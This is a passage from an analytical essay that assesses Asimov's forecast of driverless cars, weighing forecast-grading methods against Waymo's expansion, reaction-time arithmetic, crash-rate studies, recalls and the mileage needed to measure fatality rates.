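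The Brier score, the usual measure of such forecasts, also requires probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to everything and is right 45% of the time scores 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. A forecaster with the same 45% hit rate who said 45% each time would score much better than the one who said 90%.

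Karnofsky deliberately didn't ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were. He wanted to know whether people can make interesting forecasts that are reasonably likely to be right, which he considers separate from whether they know their own limits. He draws the same distinction for *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts proved accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser took the forecasts to have been made with 90–95% confidence and judged them grossly overconfident, while Karnofsky thought the hit rate was respectable.

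This is a reasonable defence of the study, but it limits what readers can conclude from the results. They can't use a hit rate of 44% to judge how much to trust any particular sentence of Asimov's, including the one about vehicles.

### Hindsight and disputed scores

The difficulty ratings are also open to doubt, because the raters knew what had happened. Arb's scale measures how far a forecast departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, which should reduce the effect of hindsight, but raters must know what that wisdom was. Someone unaware of General Motors' exhibits might give the robot-brain sentence a 5, while someone who accepted Novak's argument in Gizmodo that popular futurism had already promised everything in the essay would give it a 3 or lower.

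Informed people disagree about how difficult even well-known forecasts were. Clarke predicted in 1964 that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Arb first rated this forecast as difficult and later lowered the rating to 3. Karnofsky objected that it was more impressive than any of Clarke's forecasts that had kept a 4.

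Arb tried to extract every forecast in its files, rather than pick out striking sentences as the reviewers did. Its sample is still somewhat selective, because Arb used whatever nonfiction it could find in digital form, and writers whose ideas about the future soon looked silly may be less likely to stay famous.

Readers have also disputed individual resolutions. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb's data listed this forecast as correct. A reader pointed out that autopilots are not central control. The data collector agreed and changed the score to ambiguous, though the reader considered it a complete miss. Another reader wanted partial credit for Asimov's three-dimensional television because 3-D sets were on sale around 2014. The data collector refused because Asimov had described a cube that people could watch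 from every side.

Arb paid for corrections, which improved its data. A magazine's report card does not improve this way. But these arguments were about what the words meant, so checking the facts more carefully would not have settled them.

### Automatic and stricter grading

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, reported promising results from an attempt to automate parts of it. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, he describes having OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 extract Asimov's forecasts and score them on Arb's scale. The New York Times essay kept triggering content-filter errors, so he used an article Asimov had written for the Toronto Star. The test therefore didn't cover the robot-brain sentence.

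GPT-4o found 6 to 17 forecasts in the article, depending on the run, while o1 found 12 to 17. In a typical run the model found 15, against Arb's 14. Ten matched, and seven of those had the same score. The model was generally harsher than Arb, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring its scores closer. The resulting agreement shows that a model can imitate Arb's graders, but it doesn't show that the graders were right. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but they would still have to set a threshold for "much".

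Spicer defends subjective scoring as informative but acknowledges that it is disputed. He refers readers to Dan Luu, who graded a different group of futurists and has responded to several studies like Arb's. Luu found far lower accuracy, with 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. He got the 7% for Kurzweil from the same list of forecasts that is cited to support a widely repeated figure of 86%.

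Luu mainly objects to "rounding up", or bending loose evidence to fit a bold claim, which he accuses both futurists and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) of doing. He also objects when people credit a forecast because it vaguely resembles something that happened. Luu didn't grade Asimov in that group, so his low figures don't apply to Asimov, but his standards would affect how the robot-brain sentence is scored. He gave Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt no percentage because most of their forecasts were too vague to score. He might well have set aside the phrase "much effort" for the same reason, though a vehicle that takes a destination and drives itself there is specific enough to grade.

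## Robotaxis since 2015 and the claim about slow reflexes

On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in the two-seat car that Google had unveiled the year before. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and became a company in 2016, calls this the first fully driverless ride on public roads.

A driverless service open to the public took another five years. Waymo began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, usually with a safety driver at the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, by which time the company also served San Francisco and Los Angeles.

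Its main American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, Cruise stopped driverless operations, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

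Waymo added Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and expanded much faster in 2026. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on 1 September.

### The services in late 2026

Sources disagree slightly about how many places Waymo served after that. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counts 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Herger's table, taken from Bloomberg, lists 14 regions, so the 13 appears to be a mistake. The table treats San Francisco and San José as one region, and counting them separately gives 15.

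The fleet had at least 3,800 cars, according to the table. By November it had grown to 4,488, judging by a recall that apparently covered every car (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The best count of rides comes from California, where companies must report them to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Between July and September, Waymo drove 47.9% of its miles in the state without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

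Herger estimates around 4 million rides a month nationwide, which is probably too high. He starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco area, but Hubbard's figures imply that all of California averaged about that many that spring. San Francisco and Los Angeles had about 2,100 of the 3,800 cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave some 2.8 million rides in September, or 650,000 a week.

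Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and gave its first rides there without an employee in the car in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 in a vehicle that, like Google's prototype, has no steering wheel. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide each announced around the turn of the year that they had more than 1,000 robotaxis.

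### Operating areas and remote assistance

A Waymo passenger enters a destination in an app and gets in, and nobody in the car drives. This is the vehicle described in claim (b), although the claim did not require a finished vehicle.

The passenger can't choose just any destination, though. The operating areas in Herger's table range from 50 square miles in Dallas to 350 in Phoenix and total roughly 1,600. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports the October expansion, which brings the total to about 1,850, or around one two-thousandth of the country's land. Within these areas the cars keep to roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and since November they have stayed off freeways. McCarthy's automatic chauffeur was supposed to drive on existing roads in general.

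The cars can also get help from people when their software can't resolve something, such as cones that might or might not close a lane. A car can send a question and its camera images to a staff member elsewhere, who answers or suggests a path while the car's software continues to control the steering and brakes. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, about four for every hundred rides, or one for every 206 miles.

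Remote assistance seems compatible with claim (b), because Asimov wrote specifically of interference "by the slow reflexes of a human driver", and a person who answers a question about cones is not using reflexes. If staff steered the cars from a distance, their reaction time would matter again, and the radio link would add a delay. The cars do, however, depend on people more than the word "driverless" suggests. Waymo answers the same objection by citing an outside audit, which found that its remote assistance followed industry practice and that the cars still counted as autonomous.

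### How much faster a machine reacts

Claim (c), about the driver's slow reflexes, depends first on how long people take to brake.

Marc Green, a psychologist who reviewed the research on braking in 2000, found that drivers who know they will need to brake can get a foot onto the pedal in 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpected enters their path.

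Half a second is a reasonable working figure for a robotaxi's reaction time. A typical laser scanner completes ten sweeps a second, the software may need two or three sweeps to confirm an object is there, and the brakes take a moment to build pressure.

At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13.4 metres every second. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead and every driver, once braking, slows by 7 metres per second each second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

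| Driver | Delay | Distance before braking | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | Stops just short |
| Human who expects it | 0.75 s | 10.1 m | 14 mph |
| Human responding to a common signal | 1.25 s | 16.8 m | 26 mph |
| Surprised human | 1.5 s | 20.1 m | 30 mph |

The car reaches the child before the surprised driver begins to brake. By this calculation, Asimov was right that human reflexes are slow enough to matter.

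In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If both braked equally hard, the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second before the human, the same as the gap between the first two rows of the table.

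However, the human driver in this comparison comes from Waymo's own model. A careful driver might also have been going slower than 17 miles an hour past parked cars at a school, and so wouldn't have needed quick reflexes.

### Why reaction time is only part of safety

Machines can respond late even when their sensors work. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, far longer than any human delay in the table. But the software repeatedly reclassified her and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. In the Cruise crash, the software acted promptly but took the wrong action.

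Advocates of self-driving cars have often argued more broadly than Asimov, claiming that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events before it. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of cases, but the agency warned that this was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. A badly designed junction or a culture of speeding may have contributed earlier in the chain. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, asked the government to stop using the figure.

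Even if drivers were to blame for all 94%, a machine would prevent those crashes only if it didn't make similar mistakes. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, estimated that eliminating perception errors and drunk or drowsy driving would prevent only about a third of crashes. Many of the rest involve decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, that a machine would avoid only if its designers made it more cautious than people.

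Waymo has tried to separate the benefit of constant attention from the machine's other advantages by simulating fatal crashes from Arizona. In results published in 2022, a simulated human driver who was always sober and watching the hazard avoided 62.5% of the collisions that another driver had initiated. Waymo's software avoided 75%. Most of the benefit came from abilities that an attentive human already has. Faster reactions may explain part of the 12.5-percentage-point difference, but so may better steering or a view in all directions.

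### Crash rates beside human drivers

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. The human benchmark is the crash rate of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, calculated from police reports and weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo.

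Teoh and two colleagues at IIHS independently studied about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

| Study and type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
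|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: reportable to police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: non-fatal injury | 14 | 75 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Teoh and colleagues: hitting another car from behind | 2 | 22 | 91% | 63–98% |

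(The intervals in the first three rows follow from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.)

The last row bears most directly on claim (c), since drivers who react too late typically run into the car in front. Drivers who follow too closely or are reading a message typically crash this way too, so the row can't isolate the effect of reflexes. Other cars still often ran into the back of Waymo's cars. The rate was 40% below that for human drivers, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

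David Harkey, the president of IIHS, explains the overall result differently. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he compares the cars with human drivers "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", failings that Asimov didn't mention.

The comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting could explain the difference. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on very few miles.

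Empty cars are another problem, because a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of 64 crashes had no occupants. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. If half of all Waymo's miles carried no passenger, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still roughly a third of the human rate.

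Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, noting that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. But robotaxis would replace average human driving if people who now drive or take taxis rode in them instead. The studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers on the mapped city streets where they operate. They provide little evidence about Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese companies, or about freeways, which both studies left out.

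### Recalls and investigations

In 2026, Waymo had more trouble on freeways than anywhere else. It halted freeway rides in May and resumed them at the end of July. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Dickmanns's car had also failed at construction sites in 1995.

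The problem came back, and Rivers reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Rivers also reports a separate case in which a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November. Two days later it recalled the fleet. A second recall the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers used hand signals to hold them.

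NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update.

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus incidents or the eleven incidents in closed lanes, so the crash statistics include none of them. This is a real gap, because a car that passes a stopped school bus endangers children even when it hits nobody. Faster reflexes wouldn't have prevented these incidents. The cars had failed to understand or obey a sign, a signal or a police officer, though most human drivers understand and obey them without difficulty.

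### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's mileage provides little evidence about its death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to provide that evidence, using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3.0. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, a fleet must therefore drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death.

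Waymo's cumulative total of 271.3 million miles in June fell just short of this figure. The total through March was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the cars were adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the total would be around 360 million by early December.

McCarthy's 25,000 automobile-years of testing come to 250 million miles at 10,000 miles a year. Waymo (2023) equated its first million driverless miles with more than 80 years of average driving. That implies up to 12,500 miles a year, which would raise the total to about 310 million. Waymo has probably passed both figures. But roads are much safer than when McCarthy wrote. With human drivers, 250 million miles would have involved about twelve deaths around 1970 and would involve about three now. A fleet five times safer would have fewer than one, so his test can no longer show a five-fold improvement.

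The 275 million mile figure also applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo can't meet that condition if every fatal crash counts. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. With one death, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance rises to 435 million miles.

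The comparison also depends on which human rate is used. In data from Teoh and colleagues, human-driven vehicles on surface streets in Waymo's cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

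Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the national rate means 8.8 billion miles. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo's fleet would need more than forty years, or longer if its cars are safer than human drivers.
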